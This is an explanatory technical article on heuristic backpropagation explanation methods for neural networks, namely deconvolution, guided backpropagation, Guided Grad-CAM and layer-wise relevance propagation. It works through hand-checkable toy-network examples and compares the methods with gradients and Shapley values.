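# Heuristic Backpropagation Explanations: Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

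## What the methods explain and how ordinary backpropagation works

Heuristic backpropagation methods explain a single prediction of a neural network. For example, if a network gives an X-ray a high score for "fracture", a doctor may want to know which parts of the image produced that score. The methods work backward from the score through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a number. The best-known ones are deconvolution, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which appeared between 2013 and 2017. All of them modify backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivatives used to train a network, so they are hard to understand without knowing how ordinary backpropagation works.

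In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. A map is the list of scores, one per feature, that a method returns for one prediction. Papers also call it an attribution or a saliency map. For an image, the scores have the same layout as the pixels, so people usually view them as a heatmap, with red for features that raise the model's output and blue for features that lower it.

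A map concerns one input and one score. It does not show what the network responds to in fractures generally or what causes fractures in people.

### From the input to a score

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Most of what follows uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

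This kink is why explaining the network requires a special method. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and each feature's contribution would be its weight times its value.

The forward pass computes the network's values from the input up to the top layer. In a classifier, the top layer holds one raw score per class, called the logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Explanation methods usually explain the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they generated images that maximise a class's score. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, but its logit does not depend on those scores.

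Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

The input is x = (1, 2). The three sums are 3, −1 and 1, so the ReLUs give h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1. The output is y = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. We treat y as the logit of some class and want to know which input produced its value of 1.

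### The chain rule and the gradient map

One simple way to explain the output y is to change an input slightly and see how y changes. The partial derivative of y with respect to x₁ is the rate at which y changes when x₁ changes by a tiny amount and x₂ is held fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per input, and is called the gradient map when used as an explanation.

The chain rule of calculus gives the rates without any nudging. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in the form most useful for this subject, as a sum over paths. Follow every route from an input to the output, multiply the rates met along the way, and add up the products. In the example each route has three factors: the weight into the hidden unit, the slope of the ReLU there, and the weight out. The slope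 is 1 where the sum was positive and 0 where it was negative. (At exactly zero the ReLU has no slope, and software picks a value by convention.)

| Path | Weight in | ReLU slope | Weight out | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ → h₃ → y | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₃ → y | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

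The products for x₁ add up to 3 and those for x₂ to −1. The gradient is (3, −1).

Listing every path is impractical in a real network because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Backpropagation computes the same sums by working backward from the output and merging paths as it goes. It starts with a 1 at y and multiplies by the outgoing weights, which gives 1, 1 and −2 at the three hidden units. Multiplying by the ReLU slopes leaves 1, 0 and −2. Passing these values back through the incoming weights gives 1·1 + 0·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 3 at x₁ and 1·1 + 0·(−1) + (−2)·1 = −1 at x₂. This single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs, however many there are. In training, the same procedure computes derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights. To produce a map, it keeps the weights fixed and computes derivatives of the logit with respect to the input.

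Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient maps to deep image classifiers. In a linear score, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. They therefore replaced the network near the given image with its best linear approximation, whose weights are the gradient. They took absolute values and, for colour images, the largest value across the three channels. The maps carry information about where objects are. Using a network trained only on class labels, they drew bounding boxes from the maps for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4%. The winner, whose training included object locations, had an error of 29.9%. But taking absolute values removes the sign. In the example, (3, −1) becomes (3, 1), which no longer shows that x₂ lowers the score.

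The gradient at (1, 2) also describes only the region around that point, which is less than people tend to read into a heatmap. When x₂ is larger than x₁ and their sum is positive, the example network computes exactly 3x₁ − x₂. When x₁ is larger and the sum is still positive, it computes 2x₁, which does not depend on x₂. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a car detector. The gradient is an answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the user wanted to know what makes it a car.

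### Gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how the gradient for an input differs from that input's contribution to the output. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar should go into x₂. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, then 105,000 of the resulting 115,000 dollars come from x₁ and only 10,000 from x₂. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a dollar to each investment, while the contributions measure how much of the total comes from each.

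Multiplying each partial derivative by the value of its input gives the map for the investor's second question. For the example network, the map is (3·1, −1·2) = (3, −2). Ancona and colleagues trace the idea to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early DeepLIFT paper, and say it was originally meant to sharpen the maps. They add that nobody had worked out how much of the sharpness came from the image itself, which is a factor in the product.

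The scores 3 and −2 add up to 1, the output. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores add up to the output in every ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input of such a network by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. The example is not linear, since it has a kink wherever x₁ equals x₂, so it is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the scores add up to the output only when the model is linear.

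The shares can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to −2, a change of 3, which matches the map. Based on the map, setting x₂ to zero should raise the output by 2, but it rises only by 1, from 1 to 2. This is because the slope is −1 only while x₂ falls from 2 to 1, and the output stays flat as x₂ falls from 1 to 0.

The kink can also give two nearly identical inputs quite different explanations, even when their outputs are nearly identical. At (1.99, 2) the output is 3.97 and the map is (5.97, −2). At (2.01, 2) the output is 4.02 and the map is (4.02, 0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the main DeepLIFT paper, lists such jumps among its reasons for abandoning gradients.

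### Saturation

Their other reason is more serious. Take the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at the input (1, 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. With both inputs at zero the output would be 0. The inputs have plainly made a difference, and yet the slope of the ReLU at −1 is zero, every path to the output runs through that ReLU, and the gradient is (0, 0). Gradient times input is (0, 0) as well. (This network has a bias, so the scores no longer have to add up to the output.) The name for this is saturation: the inputs have already pushed the unit as far as it will go, and small changes no longer register.

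Removing inputs one at a time does no better, because either input alone keeps the output at 1. If x₁ is set to zero and x₂ stays at 1, the output does not change, and the same is true in reverse, so neither input appears to matter.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and turn the complaint into a requirement called sensitivity. A reference input, such as a black image, represents the absence of a signal. If an input differs from the reference in only one feature and produces a different output, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient fails this requirement at x = 2 with zero as the reference. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the reference.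 In the network with two inputs, the gradient is (1, 1) along the first half of that line and (0, 0) along the second, so each input gets ½. This split seems fair, but the method needs many gradient computations instead of one.

### Three families of methods

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) sorts the methods that explain single predictions into local linearisation, heuristic backpropagation and methods that evaluate partial inputs.

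Local linearisation approximates the network near the given input with a linear model and reads off that model's weights. Examples are the gradient map; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which runs the network on many variations of the input and fits a linear model to the results. Wäldchen and colleagues are wary of gradients because ordinary training rewards correct outputs but doesn't directly constrain the gradient with respect to the input, so in principle that gradient need not be informative. In practice it often is, which they attribute to training by gradient descent, but someone who tampers with the model afterwards can destroy the information.

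Methods that evaluate partial inputs ask what the output would be if the network had only some of the features. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. Some of these methods look for a small set that is enough to keep the prediction. Others estimate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in some order and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

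φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in a given order.

For the example network, let "absent" mean "set to zero". The output is 0 with nothing present, 2 with x₁ alone, −2 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. Two features have two orders:

| Order | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
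|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The Shapley values are (2.5, −1.5). They add up to 1, as gradient times input did, but the shares differ. Gradient times input, (3, −2), matches the table row in which x₂ is added before x₁. In that order the network stays in the region where it computes 3x₁ − x₂. The other order passes through the region where x₁ is larger, which the gradient at (1, 2) does not reflect. On the saturated network the Shapley values are (½, ½), so this method handles saturation too.

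Unlike the other maps, the Shapley value is backed by a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule that always distributes the whole payoff, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes anything, and behaves linearly when two games are added together. But the proof takes v as given, and defining v requires choosing how to represent an absent feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the choices in use lead to very different results, and concluded that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning for model explanation. They call the version above, with fixed replacement values, Baseline Shapley.

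The choice of replacement matters a great deal, even in a toy network. If the reference input for the example network is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the Shapley values become (0, −1), and x₁ gets no credit because its value is the same as in the reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists all zeros, averages and random draws among the references researchers have tried, and warns that a neutral one may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) repeats the warning for tabular data, where zero, the mean and the median can each change which features get the credit. One alternative is to average the output over plausible values of the missing features, given the ones present, but that requires a good model of the data. Without one, the network scores off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph with half its pixels blanked out, and its output on those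 may not mean much. The computation also grows quickly, because the number of feature sets to evaluate doubles with every added feature.

Sarpong and Commey group the methods differently. They put gradients and the heuristic methods together, because both need little more than a backward pass, and put integrated gradients and its relatives in a separate group. The theory of the backward methods is also unsettled. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT's basic rule and one version of LRP are equivalent to changing one column of the path table, the ReLU slopes, and then multiplying by the input or by its difference from the reference. Nine years later, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) still found no shared framework that covered gradients, LRP and the newer rules for transformers, and proposed one based on a two-player game.

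Wäldchen and colleagues define heuristic backpropagation methods as those that replace the gradient's chain rule with other rules, chosen on heuristic grounds, to pass relevance scores back to the input. Relevance is the score that such a rule assigns to a neuron or a feature. They list deconvolution as one of the earliest methods, followed by guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LRP. They describe these methods as very fast and usable in real time. They also note that, unlike the Shapley value, these methods have no theoretical guarantees about the quality of the maps, and that nearly all such methods for neural networks lack them too. The methods therefore have to be judged by practical trials, and Wäldchen and colleagues used a Connect Four tournament.

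## Changing the rule at the ReLU: deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are ordinary backpropagation with a different rule at the ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues showed this for deconvolution within weeks of its appearance by examining each type of layer in an image classifier. In a network without ReLUs, both methods would return the gradient.

### The three rules

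Take a single ReLU unit. Call its weighted sum in the forward pass z, and call the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass R. The unit passes down one of these values:

- Gradient: R · 1[z > 0]
- Deconvolution: R · 1[R > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient therefore lets any signal, positive or negative, through a unit that was active. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the deconvolution rule, which blocks negative signals and ignores whether the unit was active. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through only if it is positive and the unit was active.

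At the input (1, 2), the three hidden units of the example network pass down these values:

| Rule | h₁ (z = 3, R = 1) | h₂ (z = −1, R = 1) | h₃ (z = 1, R = −2) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 | (3, −1) |
| Deconvolution | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

From the hidden layer down, all three methods multiply by the incoming weights and sum the results. Deconvolution drops the two paths through h₃ because that unit lowers the output. It also includes the two paths through h₂, although h₂ was off and contributed nothing. Guided backpropagation keeps only the paths through h₁.

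Raising x₂ lowers the output, because x₂ feeds h₃. Without h₃, this negative effect disappears, and guided backpropagation gives x₂ the same positive score as x₁. The score of x₁ also falls, because two thirds of its slope of 3 came from lowering h₃, and neither modified rule counts that as support for the output.

### What the methods were for

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what the units in the middle of an image classifier respond to. They took the deconvolutional network, a design from earlier work on learning without labels, and used it to probe a classifier that they had already trained. The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on an image. The user picks one activation in one layer and sets all the others in that layer to zero. Three steps then carry the signal down a layer, and they repeat until it reaches the pixels: undo the pooling, apply a ReLU, and apply the layer's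 filters in reverse. (A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image.)

They used the ReLU because activations in the forward pass are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. This argument is about what a reconstruction should look like and has no bearing on how much a pixel contributed to a decision.

The pictures were useful for this purpose. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each feature map, which is the grid of outputs from one filter. The image patches behind one feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions picked out the grass in the background. Pictures of the second layer of an earlier prize-winning network also showed artefacts. Zeiler and Fergus traced these to a filter that moved four pixels at a time. Smaller filters and shorter steps cut the top-five error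 of a single network on ImageNet from 18.2% to 16.5%.

They also checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over the image. When the square covered the structure shown in the picture, the feature map's activity fell sharply. But the same experiment shows why a picture of what a unit responds to is a poor guide to the classifier's decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

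### Max-pooling switches

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a window holds 0, 3, 1 and 0, the layer passes on the 3 and discards its position. Deconvolution needs that position on the way back, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum during the forward pass, calling these records "switches", and sent the signal back there. Ordinary backpropagation also sends the signal to that position, as Simonyan and colleagues noted, because only the largest value in the window affects the output.

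Without switches, the deconvolution map barely depends on the image. The example network has no pooling, and z does not appear in the deconvolution rule, so a backward pass that starts with 1 gives the map (2, 0) for every input.

This was a practical problem for Springenberg and colleagues, whose networks had no max-pooling. Deconvolution still gave them sensible pictures of the first three layers, where one pattern can represent what a unit responds to. In higher layers, units respond to many different patterns, and the method produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Guided backpropagation fixes this with the condition z > 0. Which ReLUs are on varies from image to image, and this pattern provides the image-specific information that would otherwise come from the switches.

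The first comparison of the methods used a network with max-pooling inserted after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because adding pooling so late might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, a second comparison used a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than deconvolution.

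*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why switches were enough for Zeiler and Fergus. The largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit, since inactive units output zero. Sending the signal to the largest value therefore mostly sends it to active units, which is close to the guided rule. The match is imperfect because a window with two active units loses one of them, and a window with none still receives a signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may cause the odd texture in deconvolution pictures.

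The pictures are sharp mainly because the backward ReLU blocks negative signals. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) compared eight combinations of rules for ReLUs and pooling. Sending the signal to the centre of each pooling window, instead of to the recorded position, made the pictures only slightly less clear. Without a ReLU on the backward signal, the edges of objects were lost.

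### From units to decisions

Either method can be used to explain a decision, with no change to its rule, by starting the backward pass from a class's logit instead of a hidden unit. Simonyan and colleagues had already done this with the plain gradient. Springenberg and colleagues included pictures that started from the most active unit in the layer before the softmax, which is the winning class. By 2016, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* listed deconvolution and guided backpropagation among the methods that visualise a network's predictions by highlighting "important" pixels. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021) presents guided backpropagation to general readers as a way to see which parts of an image led to a prediction.

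*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) still runs guided backpropagation from the logit to explain a network's diagnosis of a heart condition, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the method as an improvement on noisy gradients.

The choice of starting unit has little effect on the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran one image through a network and kept its switches and ReLU pattern fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, a different unit, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started from a deep layer. The plain gradient also changed little in this test. However, Nie and colleagues found that it changed greatly from one logit to another, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave almost the same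 picture each time.

This matters less for the original purpose. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for images that strongly excited a given unit, so the choice of image already carried information about the unit. Someone explaining a decision cannot choose the image, so the method alone must connect it to the class.

### What the scores lack

The deconvolution and guided backpropagation scores do not add up to the output. In the example, each set of scores adds up to 2, but the output is 1. Multiplying by the inputs made the gradient scores add up to the output, but here it gives totals of 2 and 3.

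Evidence against the class is also mostly missing from guided maps. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation gives a pixel a positive score only if at least one path from the pixel to the output runs through active units and has a positive derivative at every step. A guided map can still contain negative numbers, because the backward pass applies the first layer's weights after its last ReLU step. But the map leaves out how the image excites units that lower the score.

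Explaining −y as well recovers the missing part for any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In the example, this gives (−2, 2), and subtracting it from (1, 1) returns the gradient, (3, −1). The method generally fails for deeper networks, where blocking a signal in one layer changes what the next layer receives. The underlying cause, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) point out in *When Explanations Lie*, is that the backward pass is no longer linear. Subtracting the guided backpropagation map for "cat" from the map for "dog" therefore generally doesn't give the map for the difference between the two logits, as it would with gradients.

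A single score from either modified method is also harder to interpret than a gradient score, which is the output's rate of change with respect to an input. Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of 1, although the output's slope with respect to x₂ is −1. The score is instead the slope of h₁, the only unit the rule kept. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that both modified methods compute an "imputed version" of the gradient, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that only the plain gradient had an immediate interpretation.

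The sharper maps were no better for locating objects, either. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs. With the network AlexNet, the plain gradient labelled 82.8% of pixels correctly, their version of the guided rule 82.3% and deconvolution 75.9%. A fixed blob in the middle of every photograph scored 79.0%, although deconvolution beat it by two points on overlap with the true object. Segmentation tests how well a map locates the object, so even a good result would not show that the classifier relied on those pixels. Two other results give more direct reason to doubt guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues proved that it approximately reconstructs the input in networks with random weights, and its maps have been found to hardly change when the last layer's weights are random.

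### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep the detail of guided backpropagation but make the map depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two animals. Their method, Grad-CAM, distinguishes the animals but gives only a coarse map.

Grad-CAM usually works at the last convolutional layer. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map there. The method computes the gradient of the class's logit y with respect to every position in Aᵏ and averages it over the positions, which gives one weight αₖ per feature map. The coarse map is then

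L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For the networks in the paper, L is a 14 by 14 grid. Guided Grad-CAM interpolates this grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers explanation maps, each for one of the two objects in a photograph, and asked them to name the object. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Deconvolution scored 53.33%, and multiplying its maps by Grad-CAM's also raised the score to 61.23%. The researchers then compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation rose from 0.168 for guided backpropagation to 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM alone already reached 0.254.

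So nearly all the improvement comes from the coarse map, which limits what we can infer from the fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the product for "tiger cat" highlights the stripes, which they consider important for that class. But the guided map shows much the same detail whichever class it explains, and Grad-CAM is too coarse to single out a stripe. The product therefore shows that the cat's region supported the class and contains stripes, but not that the stripes mattered.

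Both factors also favour positive evidence, since the ReLU in the formula removes regions that count against the class. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found that this sometimes left Grad-CAM maps that were zero everywhere, and excluded those cases from its analysis.

### Choices in practice

To explain a decision, the backward pass starts at the logit with a value of 1. Zeiler and Fergus instead started with the unit's own activation, and when that activation is positive, this only rescales the map. But a logit can be negative, and starting with a negative value produces a map for −y. The method was originally used on hidden units, where it shows what excited the unit.

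For Guided Grad-CAM, the user also chooses the layer that supplies the coarse map. According to the *Guided GradCAM* documentation for Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, the result is meaningful only if positions in that layer line up with positions in the input. They do when the input is an image and the layer is convolutional.

Captum's version of guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs that the model's code defines as modules. If the code calls ReLU as a function instead, Captum warns that the change does not take effect properly. A map identical to the plain gradient may therefore mean that the code calls its ReLUs as functions.

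The same thing happens in models that use other activation functions. Many newer networks use GELU or SiLU, smooth curves that resemble the ReLU but can output small negative values. Captum applies its rule only at ReLUs, so in a network without them, "guided backpropagation" returns the ordinary gradient.

Extending the rule to these functions requires deciding which units count as active. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU each as z times a gate. The gate is 0 or 1 for ReLU and rises smoothly from 0 to 1 for GELU and SiLU. In the backward pass, the method multiplies R by a softened gate instead of the true slope. This gate is Φ(z/τ) for ReLU and GELU, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the logistic function of z/τ for SiLU. A larger τ makes the gate less steep, so units just below the threshold contribute more.

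With τ = 1, the gates in the example network are about 1.00, 0.16 and 0.84, and the map is (2.84, −0.84). The map stays close to the gradient and keeps the negative effect of x₂, because the softened gate does not block negative signals. A guided rule for SiLU would add that block, either before or after scaling the signal. The order makes no difference at a ReLU, whose slope is never negative. SiLU has a negative slope when z is below about −1.3, so if the rule blocks negative signals first and then multiplies by the true slope, a positive signal can still come out negative.

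## Sharing out the output score: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a fixed amount and divides it among the inputs, unlike deconvolution and guided backpropagation. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier that counts local patterns.

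### The procedure

A forward pass records the activation of every neuron. The backward pass then sets the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its logit, and the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and the relevance of each neuron below is the sum of the shares it receives. This repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input.

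A propagation rule sets the shares. Under the basic rule, also called LRP-0 or the z-rule, they are proportional to what each neuron contributed to the weighted sum above it:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is its weight into neuron k in the layer above, and zₖ is the weighted sum at k, including the bias.

In the example network at (1, 2), the hidden units contribute 3, 0 and −2 to the output of 1, so those are also their relevances. The next step down looks like this:

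| Unit | Relevance | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Their sum | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 and −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | −2 | −1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | | | 3 | −2 |

The map is (3, −2). The input x₁ gets 2 through h₃ because it held h₃ down, and h₃ lowers the output.

The relevance adds up to 1 at the output, in the hidden layer and at the input. This property is called conservation, and it holds because the rule splits each neuron's relevance into fractions that add up to 1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out.

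Conservation is a weak requirement on its own, since the map (100, −99) also adds up to 1. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they gave a bad one as a warning. It divides a linear classifier's output among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The total is right, but every pixel gets the same sign as the output, so the map can't show evidence against the decision. The quality of an LRP map therefore depends mostly on the propagation rule.

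The shares depend only on the forward pass, so scaling the starting relevance scales the whole map. The user can also start from another class. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) suggests starting from the correct class when the network misclassifies an image, to see what in the image supported that class.

### Biases and the epsilon rule

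Relevance is conserved exactly only when there are no biases. A bias adds to a neuron's sum, but no lower neuron can receive its share of the relevance. Under Bach and colleagues' formula, a neuron with bias b and sum z passes down its relevance multiplied by (1 − b/z). If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias is −2, then z is 1 and the neuron passes down three times the relevance it received.

The saturated network from the first section, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), is an extreme case. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias. The bias absorbs all the relevance and the map is (0, 0), as it was for the gradient. Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can be redistributed to the neurons below. Dividing it equally at both layers gives (½, ½) here, the same as the Shapley values. This match is partly luck, because the network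 has only one hidden unit to receive the share. In a larger network, an equal split gives relevance to neurons that did not contribute to the output.

Small sums are another problem. If a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zₖ is close to zero and the ratios can become arbitrarily large. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

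The added term also absorbs relevance, and it takes the largest share from neurons with small sums. With ε = 1, the example map becomes (0.875, −0.25), which adds up to 0.625. The unit h₁, whose sum is 3, loses a quarter of its relevance, while h₃, whose sum is 1, loses half. Samek and colleagues consider this useful because it removes neurons whose evidence is weak or contradictory.

The right size of ε depends on how large the activations are. A very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* used 0.001, which hardly changes the basic rule in a network like the one in the example.

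### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The basic rule gives the map (3, −2), the same as gradient times input. The two methods give the same map for every input to every ReLU network without biases.

Write gₖ for the derivative of y with respect to aₖ, and suppose that Rₖ = aₖgₖ in some layer. At the output this is true, because the relevance is y and the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1. Substituting into the basic rule gives

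Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · gₖ

The ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 if neuron k is active, because the ReLU leaves zₖ unchanged, and 0 if the neuron is off, because aₖ = 0. These are the slopes of the ReLU, so the sum over k is the chain rule for gⱼ. Hence Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer down to the input.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the equality also holds for networks with biases, provided that the denominator includes the bias and ε is negligible. Relevance is not conserved in that case.

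So the basic rule adds nothing to the gradient and has the same faults. The worst in deep networks is the shattered gradient. The number of kinks in the network's function tends to grow very quickly with depth, and the gradient jumps so often that it looks like noise. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues found that even in a small network for handwritten digits, 38% of the relevance from gradient times input was negative. They judged this far too high for the number of pixels that were actually evidence against the digit.

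### Rules that favour positive contributions

The other main rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. They assume that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. In these rules, w⁺ equals the weight w if w is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ equals w if w is negative and zero otherwise.

The gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues credit to a 2019 overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, enlarges the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ:

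Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γw⁺ᵢₖ) · Rₖ

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows without limit it becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ · Rₖ

The alpha-beta rule is older and comes from Bach and colleagues. It divides two separate amounts, one among the positive contributions and one among the negative:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ − β · aⱼw⁻ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁻ᵢₖ) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

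With α = 1 and β = 0 it is the z-plus rule. Larger values let more negative relevance into the map.

Applied to both layers of the example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Relevance of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3, 0, −2 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5, 0, −0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
| Z-plus | 1, 0, 0 | (0.33, 0.67) | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2, 0, −1 | (2.33, 0.67) | 3 |

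The choice of rule reverses the sign of x₂'s relevance. Under the basic rule, x₂ is evidence against the output, but under z-plus it is the main evidence in favour. With the gamma rule, the sign changes at exactly γ = 0.5. The network and input are the same throughout, and the first three maps all satisfy conservation.

The negative sign is correct here, since removing x₂ raises the output. The z-plus rule does not capture this effect because it gives h₃ no relevance, much as guided backpropagation blocks the signal there.

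Samek and colleagues favour positive contributions because, in a deep stack of convolutional layers, it is often hard to tell whether a single pixel counted for or against the class. They prefer to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favouring positive contributions does this. The maps are smoother and easier to read, but they lose some evidence against the class, and the reader cannot see how much. Z-plus maps also tend to look alike whichever class they explain. Montavon and colleagues still made z-plus their default for hidden layers, partly because it is supported by a derivation called deep Taylor decomposition.

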